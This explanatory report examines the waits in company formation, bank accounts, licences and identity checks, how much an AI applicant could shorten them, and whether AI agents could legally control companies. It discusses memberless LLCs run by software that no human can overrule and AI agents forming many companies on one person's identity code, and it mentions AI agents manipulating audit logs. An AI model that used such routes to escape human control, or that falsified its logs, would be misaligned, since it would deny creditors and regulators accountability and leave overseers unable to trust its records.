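# How long company formation, bank accounts, licences and permits take, and which of these waits an AI could shorten

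## What the gates are and what a waiting time is made of

A gate is a permission or registration that someone else must grant before an activity becomes lawful or practically possible. The gatekeeper is the registry, bank, regulator, planning authority or court that grants or refuses it. Before a business can do much, a registry has to record the company and a bank has to agree to hold its money. Depending on the trade and the place, public authorities may also have to license the activity and approve the building.

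An AI that could plan and write far faster than people would still have to pass these gates to act in the legal economy at any scale. How much sooner than a human founder it could hold companies, money, licences and buildings depends on what takes up the waiting time. It could fill in forms, draft plans and answer an official's questions faster, but that would not make a planning committee meet any earlier.

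### The four gates

Forming a company creates a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Founders mostly choose some type of limited liability company, whose owners risk only what they have put in. The World Bank's *General Methodology*, a guide to how the bank compares business conditions across countries, lists several benefits of registration, including the services of courts and banks and, for employees, social security. The work usually starts before the filing and continues after it, for example with tax registration. Registries also ask who the company's directors are and, in many countries, who its beneficial owner is, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls it.

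A company can legally exist without a bank account, but it can hardly pay suppliers or take money from customers. Before opening an account, a bank carries out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who the applicant is, who owns it and what the account is for. Banks are mostly private firms that decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and they can often turn away an applicant whose papers are in order.

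Licences cover particular activities, and an authority may apply one to a firm, a professional, a product or a place. Some apply to ordinary businesses. A small firm in Peru needs an operating licence and a certificate of building safety, according to Infobae's *¿Mejor me hago informal?* (2026). In Guatemala, firms must register cosmetics, household hygiene products and dental equipment, among other goods, with the health ministry.

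The last gate concerns land and buildings. The World Bank treats buying, leasing and building premises as three separate routes, which between them involve property transfers, building permits and environmental permits. This gate may hardly affect a software firm in a rented office, but a factory or a data centre cannot avoid it.

The gates often come in a fixed order. A bank will normally want proof that a company exists before opening an account in its name, and a licensing authority may want to inspect the company's premises, so the company has to lease them first.

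### The parts of a wait

Applicant-side time is the part of a wait that the applicant spends preparing, filing and answering questions. Gatekeeper-side time is the part that the file spends with the gatekeeper, first in a queue and then under review. If a document is missing, the official sends the file back for the applicant to correct, and in many offices the corrected file joins the queue again, so each round of correction adds to both.

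Other parts of the wait involve no desk work by either side. A waiting period is a minimum time set by law that must pass however good the application is. A typical example is the period in which neighbours can object to a building. Some steps need a particular person or physical work, such as a signature before a notary, an inspector's visit or a survey of the ground. German law, for instance, requires certain company documents to be notarised.

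Unlike a waiting period, a decision deadline sets the maximum time the gatekeeper is supposed to take. The wait can still be longer, because the clock often starts only when the application is complete, and missing the deadline may have no consequence. Under some laws, though, an application counts as approved if the authority has not answered in time. *La tiranía de la burocracia*, an opinion column in Prensa Libre, explains this rule, which Spanish-speaking lawyers call positive administrative silence.

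Guatemala's product register shows how a rule that treats official silence as consent can fail. The published time for an entry is 15 to 20 working days, but in 2025 a file took five to eight months, according to ministry records reported in Infobae's *Guatemala ocupa el puesto 24 de 27 por las horas necesarias* (2026). Sigfrido Lee of CIEN, a Guatemalan economic research centre, said applicants could not invoke silence because no regulation makes the published time binding, so there is no date from which silence could count as consent.

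### What speed buys

A simple formula separates what a faster applicant can cut from what it cannot. Let *a* be the applicant-side time of an ordinary applicant, *s* the factor by which another applicant works faster, and *g* everything else. The total wait is then

T(s) = a/s + g

The term *g* is the floor, the time that would remain if the applicant's own work took no time. Amdahl's law describes the same relation in computing, where speeding up one part of a program can save at most the time that part took.

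In an invented example, a wait lasts 100 days, of which 60 are the applicant's own work. If the applicant works twice as fast, the wait falls to 70 days. At ten times the speed it is 46 days, and at a hundred times 40.6, but it never falls below 40. The first doubling saves 30 days, while going beyond a tenfold speed-up saves at most six more. An applicant with unlimited speed would finish 2.5 times as fast as an ordinary one. That ratio is (a + g)/g, where a is the applicant's own time and g is the rest of the wait, so it depends only on what share of the wait is the applicant's own work.

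The applicant's own work takes up nearly all of the time in one Ukrainian public service and very little in another. The figures come from Мінфін's *Відкрити бізнес в Україні виявилося у 6,5 раза швидше, ніж у Німеччині* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian finance site. Registering as a sole trader through the state portal Diia takes about ten minutes to fill in the form and, if the checks go through, up to a minute for automatic registration. Filling in the form ten times faster would therefore cut the total from eleven minutes to two. The portal also offers a combined application that can cover registration, the choice of tax regime, a bank account and a cash register. That form takes 10 to 40 minutes to fill in, and processing takes one to ten working days. The form therefore accounts for at most about 8% of the total working time, and usually much less.

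These minutes exclude whatever the founder did before opening the form, and a food producer or a factory would need further permits afterwards. But the comparison suggests that automating the gatekeeper's side matters more than improving the applicant's. Saving a few minutes on the form barely changes the total when a person has to review the file, but when software decides, the minimum wait is close to zero and the total depends almost entirely on the applicant's speed.

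The formula treats *g* as a constant, but a careful applicant can reduce it by avoiding rounds of correction. Suppose the 40 days in the example consist of two 15-day rounds of queueing and review, plus a ten-day period for objections. An applicant whose first file needs no correction has a minimum wait of 25 days and, working at ten times normal speed, would finish in 31 days instead of 46. This gain comes from a better first file, since working faster would not remove the second round. Whether an AI would avoid that round depends on why gatekeepers send files back. A missing attachment is easy to foresee, but an official's doubt about whether the business plan is genuine may not be.

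When there are several gates, the total wait also depends on whether they must be passed one after another. If four gates have floors of 5, 20, 30 and 90 days and each is a condition for the next, the combined floor is 145 days. If the applicant can file for all four on the same day, it drops to 90 days, the longest of the four. A well-organised applicant may find some steps that can run side by side, but how many depends on the law or the gatekeepers' own practice.

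### What happens when everyone files faster

T(s) describes one application. An AI could also prepare hundreds at once, and so could every other applicant with access to the same tools. The queue depends on how many applications arrive, so it would no longer be constant.

The simplest model in queueing theory has one office that deals with files in order of arrival. Files arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and the office can handle μ a day on average, with the time per file varying at random too (in the textbook version, both follow exponential distributions). As long as λ stays below μ, the average time from a file's arrival to the decision is

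W = 1/(μ − λ)

If an office can process ten files a day and eight arrive each day, the average file takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If 9.5 arrive, it takes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days. Arrivals rise by less than a fifth, but the wait quadruples. The review itself takes a tenth of a day in both cases, and the rest is queueing.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the model has no stable average wait. At twelve arrivals a day the backlog grows by two files a day, so after a hundred working days a new file joins behind some 200 others and waits twenty days. If easier drafting brings in more applications, applicants who prepare their files faster can therefore lengthen everyone's wait, including their own. Files resubmitted after correction also count as arrivals, so a hasty application that has to be corrected would join the queue twice.

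Better applications, by contrast, would shorten the wait, because an official gets through a clear and complete file more quickly. If tidier files raised the office's capacity from ten to twelve a day, the average at 9.5 arrivals a day would be 0.4 days, slightly less than it was originally. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and may differ from office to office. Real offices also differ from the model because they sort files by difficulty, work overtime or raise fees when the pile grows. The shape of the curve still applies to them, so an office that already runs close to capacity has little room for extra files.

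Governments can also increase the gatekeeper's capacity, as Guatemala did. The time to register a product there fell from 5–8 months in 2025 to 2–3 months between January and May 2026, without any change in how fast applicants wrote. The ministry had added evaluators at the end of 2025, begun to treat simple and complex products differently, and relaunched its electronic platform. Infobae reports that CIEN credited the added staff and internal production targets. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

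### How researchers measure the wait

Published figures for the same country can differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because researchers chose to count different things. *Doing Business*, a World Bank project that began in 2002, was the standard reference for many years. Its first report, in 2003, covered 133 economies and its last, in 2019, covered 190. For the company gate, it recorded the number of procedures, the time, the cost and the minimum capital that a small or medium-sized domestic company needed to start. It looked at very few places within a country. In the United States it covered only New York and Los Angeles, according to the Yellowhammer News column *So you want to start a business*. In September 2021, after irregularities came to light in the data of some editions, the bank's management decided to replace the project.

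The successor is *Business Ready*, or B-READY. It covers ten topics, from business entry to insolvency, and scores each economy on three pillars: the quality of the rules, the public services that support them, and how efficiently the two work together in practice. The bank collects the data from questionnaires that experts in each economy fill in, and from interviews that contractors hold with business owners and managers. The interviews cover 150 to more than 1,000 firms per economy, depending on its size, and a third of the economies are surveyed each year.

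The World Bank takes registration times from the experts alone. It argues that a company is founded only once, and an existing firm may be remembering a procedure from many years ago. The bank asks three to five incorporation lawyers, notaries or tax advisers per country (as few as two in the smallest economies) and takes the median of their estimates. Governments may also fill in the questionnaire, but the bank uses their answers only as a check. Everyone answers for the same standard case, a limited liability company of the country's most common type in its largest business city. In the 2026 edition, the domestic version of that company has five shareholders and five employees.

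This makes countries comparable, but the figure describes a typical case handled by people who have done it many times, not by a first-time founder. It is also a median of five estimates, so it gives no information about an applicant who waits three times as long. The expert's estimate may be more useful for judging how much time an AI could save, since a capable AI would presumably file like an experienced professional. But an expert's total does not show how much of the time the applicant takes and how much the gatekeeper takes.

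In the World Bank's *B-READY 2025* report, economies scored higher on average for their written rules than for efficiency in practice, so a statute is a poor guide to how long any gate takes to pass. The report came out on 29 December 2025 and was the newest edition on the bank's site in May 2026. The bank has also issued a methodology handbook for the 2026 edition.

The *Index of Bureaucracy* has a much wider scope. The Adam Smith Center for Economic Freedom at Florida International University produces it with partner institutes in the countries it covers. The 2026 edition estimates how many hours a small company needs to complete every procedure before it can operate legally in each of 27 countries, 20 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. The estimate includes local permits and time spent waiting for approvals, according to UA.News' *Launching a small business in Germany requires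 nearly 4,000 hours*, which summarises a Euronews report. The estimate excludes fees. Germany had the highest total, at 3,942 hours, and France the lowest, at 223. The mean was 1,638.

The hours are hard to convert into calendar time. The previous edition, *Index of Bureaucracy 2025* (Levy-Carciente, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025), converted its average of 1,850 hours both into 77 days of 24 hours and into 231 working days of eight hours. These can't both be the length of the same wait. If the researchers count all 24 hours of each day a permit spends in an office, dividing by eight triples the wait. If they count only working hours, dividing by 24 makes it far too short. The table applies both conversions to the 2026 figures.

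| Country | Hours to open a small business | In eight-hour days | In 24-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 223 | 28 | 9 |
| Italy | 303 | 38 | 13 |
| Portugal | 335 | 42 | 14 |
| Ukraine | 603 | 75 | 25 |
| Spain | 707 | 88 | 29 |
| Guatemala | 1,377 | 172 | 57 |
| Mean of 27 countries | 1,638 | 205 | 68 |
| Peru | 3,853 | 482 | 161 |
| Germany | 3,942 | 493 | 164 |

Germany's figure can thus be read as anything from five and a half months to about two working years. Most press reports chose the longer reading. The ambiguity affects the ranking less than the durations, provided that the national teams all counted in the same way.

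In the German total, municipal permits and registration account for about 2,400 hours, and identification and entry in registers for another 1,440 or so. Sary Levy-Carciente, the lead author, blamed complex local requirements, paper documents and approvals that have to be obtained one after another. The total is an average for three kinds of business, weighted by their sectors' shares of the economy. A car dealer with a repair workshop needs 2,056 hours, while a pig and grain farm or a maker of machine tools may need 8,633, partly because of a full environmental permit. Germany's governing coalition has promised a digital service that would register a company within 24 hours, but even if it kept that promise, the 2,400 municipal hours would remain. In Peru, the municipal licence and the safety certificate similarly account for 1,879 of the 3,853 hours.

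The index's publisher wants the state to play a smaller role in business, and its partner in Peru is a taxpayers' association whose president is campaigning to replace prior permits with later inspections. These views don't make the hours wrong, but the choice of what to include raises the total.

A second index with almost the same name shows how much such choices can change the result. The Slovak institute INESS and its partners in the 4liberty network publish a *Bureaucracy Index*, which inspired the Florida one. According to 4liberty.eu, it adds up the hours of administrative work for two model businesses, a small industrial firm and a small hotel. *INESS:Malé firmy každý rok stratia papierovaním vyše 32 pracovných dní*, a report by the news agency TASR, gives the index's 2026 averages for starting a firm as 70 hours in Ukraine, 62 in Slovakia and 26 in Poland. The Florida index's figure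 for Ukraine is 603.

The 70 hours and the 603 come from indices that cover different firms, and the unit of the 603 is uncertain. If the 70 hours were the applicant's time and the 603 were the whole wait, an infinitely fast applicant would save about 12%. That percentage is at best a hint that paperwork makes up the smaller share.

All of these measures assume that the application is eventually approved. The Yellowhammer News column calls this their biggest limitation, because public boards decide on liquor licences and new construction under pressure from citizens, and the outcome can be hard to predict. Refusals lengthen the expected wait, and a faster applicant can do little to offset this. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the applicant starts again after every refusal, the average total wait is T(s)/p. With an even chance of refusal, the average wait for the applicant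 who is ten times faster rises from 46 days to 92.

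## Forming a company

Forming a company can be the quickest of the four steps. In the UK, a founder who has already proved their identity can usually register a company within a day, and Delaware offers one-hour filing for a fee. In some other countries, registration takes weeks or months.

### From the name to the tax number

The steps are easiest to follow in the UK, where nearly all of them happen online. The founder first chooses a name. Anyone can check whether it is available through a free, automated search of the register at Companies House, the British company registry.

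The company also needs articles of association, the main part of its constitution, which set out how the directors and shareholders make decisions. Founders can write their own, but the ordinary online route requires the government's standard text, known as model articles, according to *Set up a limited company*, official guidance for businesses in Northern Ireland. Using an AI to draft articles would therefore save no time on that route.

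Next, the founder must name at least one director and declare the company's "people with significant control". This is the British term for beneficial owners, and it includes anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. A company secretary is optional. Each director and beneficial owner needs a personal code from an identity check.

The company must also have a registered office. Since March 2024 the office has had to be at an address where documents will reach somebody acting for the company, and a PO box no longer qualifies (*Companies House reform*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 2026).

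Companies House usually registers a company within 24 hours if the founder applies online, which costs £100, according to *Set up a private limited company*, the British government's guide. Applying by post costs £124 and takes eight to ten days. Companies House issues a certificate of incorporation, which confirms that the company legally exists. The same application usually sets the company up for Corporation Tax, and the founder can also use it to register as an employer.

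Companies House will incorporate a company on the same day for £156, but only if the applicant files through specialist software. An AI agent could probably use such software at least as easily as a website.

Software can handle the name search, the payment and usually the first tax registration for a UK company. The procedure requires a real address and at least one identified human, but no notary. An official may also intervene, because Companies House has had the power since March 2024 to query and reject information that it would previously have recorded unchallenged.

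### Buying a place in the queue

The US state of Delaware says it is the legal home of 67.6% of the Fortune 500, along with thousands of subsidiaries of foreign companies. It lists only a few steps for forming a company. The founder chooses a name and a type of company, engages a registered agent and files a certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Division of Corporations requires every business entity to keep a registered agent, which is a person or firm in Delaware that receives official papers on the entity's behalf.

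The Delaware Division of Corporations offers faster processing for a fee on top of the normal filing fee. Next-business-day service costs $50 to $100, and same-day service costs $100 to $200 if the filing arrives before 2 p.m. Two-hour service costs $500 and one-hour service costs $1,000. The division accepts one-hour filings until 9 p.m.

Delaware has offered an even faster service, with a target of 30 minutes. The state could charge up to $7,500 for it, according to Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021). *Delaware Delays*, an undated post by Capitol Services, a company that files documents for clients, gives the actual price as $1,500. According to the post, the state did not guarantee the half hour, but officials moved the request ahead of all others and reduced the charge if they missed the target.

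Applicants who pay nothing extra wait much longer. When Capitol Services wrote its post, routine filings were more than a month behind. BizReport's *How To File A Delaware Certificate Of Formation For Your LLC* (2026), a commercial guide, puts the usual wait for a limited liability company at about ten business days. The Division warns that processing times depend on how many filings come in and that errors cause delays. Filings wait in a queue like the one described in the previous section, but applicants can pay to move to the front, and each paid request makes the routine filings behind it wait a little longer.

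Applicants can pay Delaware to process a filing faster, but they can't shorten the state's processing time by working faster or more skilfully. The sums are small for a well-funded applicant. BizReport gives the basic filing fee as $110, and one-hour service adds $1,000, so forming a hundred limited liability companies would cost $111,000 with that service or $11,000 without it. The state also charges each company $300 in tax every year.

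### Three days to eighty

Few countries are this quick. The World Bank's first *Business Ready* report, from 2024, covered 50 economies. Registering a domestic firm in them took between three and 80 days, and registering a foreign one took up to 106, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

The Philippines was among the slowest economies. Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the time to form a company there fell from about 75 days to 53 for domestic firms and from about 106 to 77.5 for foreign firms, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). The 106 days match the maximum for all 50 economies, so the Philippines was probably the slowest of them for foreign firms.

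The 29% fall in one year for domestic firms is large, but there are reasons for caution. The newspaper got the figures from the Philippine government's anti-red-tape agency, which has an interest in reporting improvement. Each estimate relies on so few experts that replacing one or two could change the result. The country's overall score for business entry, which covers more than time, rose only from 48.49 to 50.25.

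These estimates also cover more of the process than the British figure of 24 hours, which measures only the time from filing to registration. This explains some of the gap between one day and 53. The estimates do not show how much of the 53 days a Philippine founder would save if every document took a minute to write.

In Germany a notary has to identify the founders of a limited company and certify its founding documents, so the company can't be registered without at least one notary appointment.

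### The EU's 48-hour company

To give founders an alternative to such national procedures, the European Commission proposed a new type of company, EU Inc., on 18 March 2026. It would exist alongside the national types in all 27 member states. On its *EU Inc* page, the Commission promises entirely online registration within 48 hours for at most €100.

Under the proposal, a founder could apply through a central EU website or a national register. According to the European Parliament's summary, *28th regime corporate legal framework*, only the central website would offer the 48-hour route, and only to companies that adopt standard articles. The company would also receive its tax and VAT numbers without resubmitting its papers. This may save more time than the 48-hour deadline in countries where the tax office now asks for the papers again.

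Parliament had asked for something similar in January 2026, when it voted 492 to 144 for recommendations that included digital registration within 48 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament backs fast-track company creation in harmonised rules push*).

The member states' governments adopted their position in the Council on 23 October 2026. They kept the 48 hours and the €100 limit, but according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Inc* (2026), the 48 hours would exclude weekends and public holidays, so a founder who applies on a Friday afternoon could wait until Tuesday afternoon. Authorities could also pause this period, or take longer to examine an application in exceptional cases where they find a specific problem. Member states could delay or refuse registration on suspicion of money laundering, terrorist financing or other crimes.

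The 48 hours would therefore be a deadline for deciding straightforward cases. An applicant whose ownership looks odd to an official could wait much longer, even if it answers questions quickly.

Parliament has had more trouble agreeing on the details. Its legal affairs committee twice failed to find a majority for the draft report by René Repasi, the member in charge of the proposal, according to Antena 3's *Planul perfect al Comisiei pentru start-upuri se destramă*, a Romanian report based on Euronews. The main obstacle appears to be workers' rights. The European Trade Union Confederation argues that gaps in the proposal would set off a race to the bottom on pay and job protection, and Repasi says the Commission's text had no safeguards against abuse of employees. The founders who campaigned for EU Inc. complain that months of negotiation are emptying it of substance.

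In early December 2026 Parliament still had no position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin without one. The Council also wants 21 months between the regulation entering into force and applying. With that delay, nobody could form an EU Inc. before October 2028, even if the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2027.

### Identity checks in the UK

The UK, by contrast, has added a step to company registration. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity. Existing directors and beneficial owners got a 12-month transition period, with individual due dates. Companies House (2025) acknowledges on its blog that registration had long relied heavily on trust, with few formal checks on who was behind a business.

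Most people verify their identity with the phone app for GOV.UK One Login, the government's common sign-in system. The app accepts biometric passports from any country, British photo driving licences and several kinds of British residence and work permit. Some UK residents can instead show photo ID at a post office, or answer security questions if they have bank details and a National Insurance number. Anyone who can't or won't use One Login can go to an authorised corporate service provider, which is an accountant, solicitor or similar firm under anti-money-laundering supervision. The provider checks the documents itself and may charge a fee.

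Anyone who passes the identity check receives an 11-character personal code. The online service requires a code for every director and beneficial owner before it will register a company, according to Companies House's *Identity verification*. People normally take the check only once and can use the same code for every company they run or own.

Verifying an identity for Companies House through the app takes about 2.4 minutes on average, according to the solicitor Kerry Southworth (2026) in *Six months into Companies House identity verification process*. Her firm tried several of the verification routes and found them fairly painless. She describes delays afterwards, when people link their verification code to an existing entry on the register. The name and date of birth must match exactly, so a man listed as William on his passport but Bill on the register is rejected. Correcting the entry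 requires paper filings and can take weeks. First-time founders should mostly avoid this problem because they have no existing entry to correct.

Some people find the identity check much harder. In comments under the registry's blog post, one director reported finishing in about 20 minutes after a failed attempt, but others described days without progress. One woman with neither a current passport nor a driving licence expected her only remaining route to cost more than £100. People who have problems are more likely to comment, so these complaints don't show how common the problems are. In a Companies House survey, 86% of customers found the check straightforward. But the registry accepts that One Login will fail for some genuine people, so it must offer another route.

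Compliance rose steadily during the transition. In January 2026, Companies House chief executive Andy King (2026) reported in *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* that more than 2.5 million people had codes. By June, nearly four million had verified their identity and linked it to their roles, according to the government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*. Companies House had originally expected six to seven million people to need the check.

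By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were in a compliance or enforcement process, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House counted 12.18 million verified appointments, 85.55% of those due by then. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* notes that each appointment is a role, and one person may hold several.

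The penalties so far have been light. Courts have convicted 131 defendants of failing to file a confirmation statement where an unverified identity made the offence worse, and fined them a total of £32,745, or about £250 each. On 16 September 2026 three directors became the first to be convicted under the identity rules themselves, and were fined £80 to £307. One of them had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague go on acting as a director, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*.

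Fines of this size would hardly deter an organised fraudster. Refusing to register the company matters more. ABC Money reports that better detection had stopped over 2,700 suspicious incorporations, and King says the registry's enforcement teams already use AI to find anomalies. A hundred near-identical applications under one director's code would probably attract attention, even if each was complete and correct.

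The law will eventually require anyone who files documents at Companies House to have a verified identity, except employees of authorised providers. Firms that file for others will have to become authorised providers. The government planned the change for 2026, but in August it postponed it to November 2027 at the earliest. The registry has promised at least six months' notice, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*.

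Until the change in 2027, the person who submits the form does not need to pass the check, provided that the directors and owners named in it have done so. Companies House expects people to share their codes with those they trust to file for them. In practice, an AI agent could therefore prepare and submit an application using the codes of people willing to share them. The 2027 change would tie the filing to an identified person or an authorised firm. Whether an AI could lawfully be a director or owner is a separate question.

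Britain now makes founders prove who they are and still registers companies within a day, so identity checks and fast registration conflict less than they seem to. The EU may also end up with both. Repasi's draft report would make authorities verify applicants' identity and legal capacity and check for hidden owners and identity fraud, according to Mondaq's *EU Connect Snippet*. The added delay would depend mainly on whether software can do these checks, as it does for most people in the UK.

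### What owners must disclose

An identity check confirms that a person is real but not that they control the company, so many countries separately require companies to report their beneficial owners.

In the UK, founders report a company's beneficial owners during registration. Someone who becomes a beneficial owner later has to supply a personal code when the company adds them to the register, or within 14 days afterwards. The weak point is ownership through other companies. If the controlling shareholder is itself a company, the law will require one of its officers to verify their identity, but Mishcon de Reya could find no date for this change. Planned limits on companies that act as directors of other companies have no date either. They would ban overseas companies from this role and allow a British company only if all its own directors are human.

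Companies House also warns people not to sell or give away their identity to someone who wants to set up a company, because they will be legally responsible for debts that others take out in their name. Using a willing person's identity is the simplest way around the check, since a real person with a real passport can pass it in minutes and then let somebody else run the company. Companies House says verification makes impersonation much harder "but not impossible", and verification does even less to stop a person who takes part willingly.

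A 2021 US law was meant to make most small companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Under that rule, only certain companies formed abroad must still report. Delaware's list of formation steps includes neither an identity check nor a report on owners. A founder could therefore form a Delaware company without entering its owners in any government ownership register, although a bank would still ask who they were.

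### How low the floor is

The table compares the fastest time officially offered with the time in practice. The German time is the *Index of Bureaucracy*'s figure for identification and entry in registers, converted into days by both methods.

| Place | Fastest official offer or promise | Time in practice | Who must prove their identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Same day, for £156 | Usually within 24 hours online, 8–10 days by post | Every director and beneficial owner |
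| Delaware | One hour, for $1,000 on top of the filing fee | About ten business days for a routine filing | No identity check among the state's listed steps, but a registered agent in Delaware is compulsory |
| Germany | 24 hours, promised by the governing coalition | 60 to 180 days, including several registers | The founders, before a notary |
| EU Inc. | 48 hours, without weekends and holidays | Not yet in force | Still under negotiation |

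For someone with a verified identity and an address, forming a company takes at least about one day in the UK and one hour in Delaware. An AI that prepares the application faster saves a larger share of the total time where the registry's wait is shorter. Suppose an ordinary founder spends four hours on preparation and an AI spends none. With the usual 24-hour wait in the UK, the AI would cut the total from 28 hours to 24, a saving of 14%. With Delaware's paid one-hour service, it would cut the total from five hours to one, a saving of 80%.

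Either saving is only four hours, which hardly matters to someone who wants a single company but matters more to someone who wants hundreds. In the UK, the human has to pass the identity check only once, and each further company then needs a form, a fee and the same code. An AI agent could complete the forms in parallel. The remaining limits are whether the registry would accept so many companies from one person and whether that person would take responsibility for them all.

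Every British company must also file a £50 confirmation statement each year, and it cannot do so unless all its directors have verified their identity. If the human director of a hundred companies withdraws, the AI has to find a replacement who will take on all of them.

A newly registered company still has no bank account, and registration doesn't entitle it to practise a regulated trade or put up a building. A British company that didn't register for Corporation Tax when it was formed must do so within three months of starting business, and one that wants to employ people must also register as an employer.

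## Whether an AI can stand behind a company

The hundred British companies in the last example all depend on one human director. Whether an AI needs such a person depends on its role. It may fill in the forms for a founder, manage a company that people own, or control a company that has no human owner or manager. These cases raise different legal problems, though press reports often blur them.

Using an AI to fill in the forms raises few questions about who stands behind the company. The founder is still the applicant, and the registry records the same names as it would if an accountant had prepared the papers.

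Liability is harder to settle when AI agents manage the company. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a start-up whose founder hands market research, product design and the pitch to investors to AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. The founder still owns the company, but AI agents have no legal personality, and Kolt thinks it could be difficult to hold the founder liable for what autonomous agents do.

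How much an AI may manage also depends on the type of company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). A limited liability company (LLC) needs no board. Its owners, called members, use a contract called an operating agreement to decide who runs it, and this contract can replace many of the statute's default rules. Some legal scholars think this freedom makes it possible to remove people from the company altogether.

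### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued for more than a decade that US law already allows software to control an LLC. In his method, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and then resigns. If the company survives the resignation, it can still own property and sign contracts, and no human has the right to overrule the software.

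An LLC left without members may not survive, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had none for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that some of these rules are defaults that the operating agreement can change. In a variation on his method, two LLCs become each other's only member before their founders resign, so neither is ever without a member. Arbel and colleagues describe this as control through "private ordering", meaning that the founder gets by contract what no legislature has expressly granted.

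Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could operate through existing types of company, but he saw this as a danger. Companies are cheap and easy to form, often without disclosing who controls them, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. American states also compete for registration fees, so a state that tightened its rules alone would lose business to the others.

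A 2023 essay in *Science* brought the argument to a wider audience. John Nay, who co-wrote it, runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI legal services. He and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, restate the essay's claim in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), writing that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that AI runs without a human in charge.

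That is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it. If a creditor challenged such a company, a judge could reject Bayern's reading of the statute, decide that the legislature wrote the LLC laws for companies with members, and treat the company as dissolved or the founder as still its owner.

Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez herself has told Delaware's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's company rules. The essay is about operating a company, not starting one, so her remark does not contradict it. In Bayern's method, too, a human forms the company and then hands it over.

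Idaho passed a law ruling out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws may not stop Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. House Bill 469, which Ohio legislators introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from managing companies. It was not yet law when *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a 2026 post on the technology blog Rentier Digital, mentioned Ohio's plans.

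Tax offices and banks are a more immediate obstacle than judges. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, asks for the name of a human who controls the company, and banks ask who owns it. The founder could answer truthfully and resign the next day, but the answers would then be out of date, and the company would have nobody to name if the bank asked again.

### Manfred's company

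An AI agent called Manfred formed its own LLC on 1 May 2026, according to the people behind it. It used software from ClawBank, which lets AI agents form companies in any US state and apply for tax numbers and accounts. ClawBank calls the result a "zero-human company". According to Rentier Digital, Manfred obtained an employer identification number (EIN), which the IRS uses to identify a business, within seconds, and then opened a bank account.

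The same account undermines that description. Justice Conder, the developer from Kent, Ohio, who ran the agent, signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would have to answer for its debts and for harm it caused. The article also claims that the process needed no human signature, which can't be true if Conder signed. It reproduces neither the registration nor the tax application, so the only source for the guarantee is an unreliable article.

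The tax rules are better evidence. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, every EIN applicant except a government body must name a "responsible party", who must be a human being who ultimately owns or controls the business. CPA Practice Advisor, a magazine for accountants, adds that this person needs a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. If Manfred's company got its EIN in the ordinary way, the form contained a human's name and tax number, presumably Conder's.

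The speed is also weak evidence of the AI's ability, because the IRS issues the number immediately to anyone who applies online and meets the conditions. An agent completing the whole sequence without help would be new, but the only evidence for that is the word of Conder and ClawBank, which has a product to sell. On this evidence, Manfred filled in the forms and may now manage the company, but a human stands behind it.

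### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware House of Representatives draft bill dated 2 June, would create a type of company whose business is run by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, but only its owner could start a lawsuit on its behalf.

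The AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, who appoints the AI agent and provides the capital. It would dissolve if it lost its member, so Bayern's method would not work for it.

AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a state exempts approved firms from some of its rules. Only Delaware companies and similar organisations could apply, and the successful applicant would become the AIC's "responsible member". It would have to name a human representative, who would accept the authority of Delaware's courts but wouldn't become liable for the AIC's debts. The application form would also ask about the criminal convictions of key staff.

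Creditors would depend mainly on the capital requirement. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, *M*. If *A* stands for the AIC's total assets, *L* for its liabilities, including contingent ones, and *C* for its cash and short-term securities, the AIC must satisfy

A > L + M and C ≥ M

If the minimum were $100,000, for example, an AIC with liabilities of $250,000 would need more than $350,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or near-cash assets. It must also have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. If it falls short, the member has to put in more money, and creditors can enforce that duty.

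In return, besides the usual limited liability, the draft would stop claimants from arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent, provided it had enough capital at the time. The member would still be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or if it knew or should have known that the AIC was acting outside its stated purpose.

Under the draft, the AI agent would have to document every action in a signed record that state officials could inspect. Liability often depends on what a person knew or intended, so the draft presumes that the agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

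*AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fasken, casts doubt on whether these safeguards would work reliably. In recent security incidents, AI agents have manipulated records and audit logs, so an AIC's log might be least reliable when investigators most need it. The analysis also raises the questions of who would pay if an AIC caused more damage than its capital could cover, and whether the state should require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

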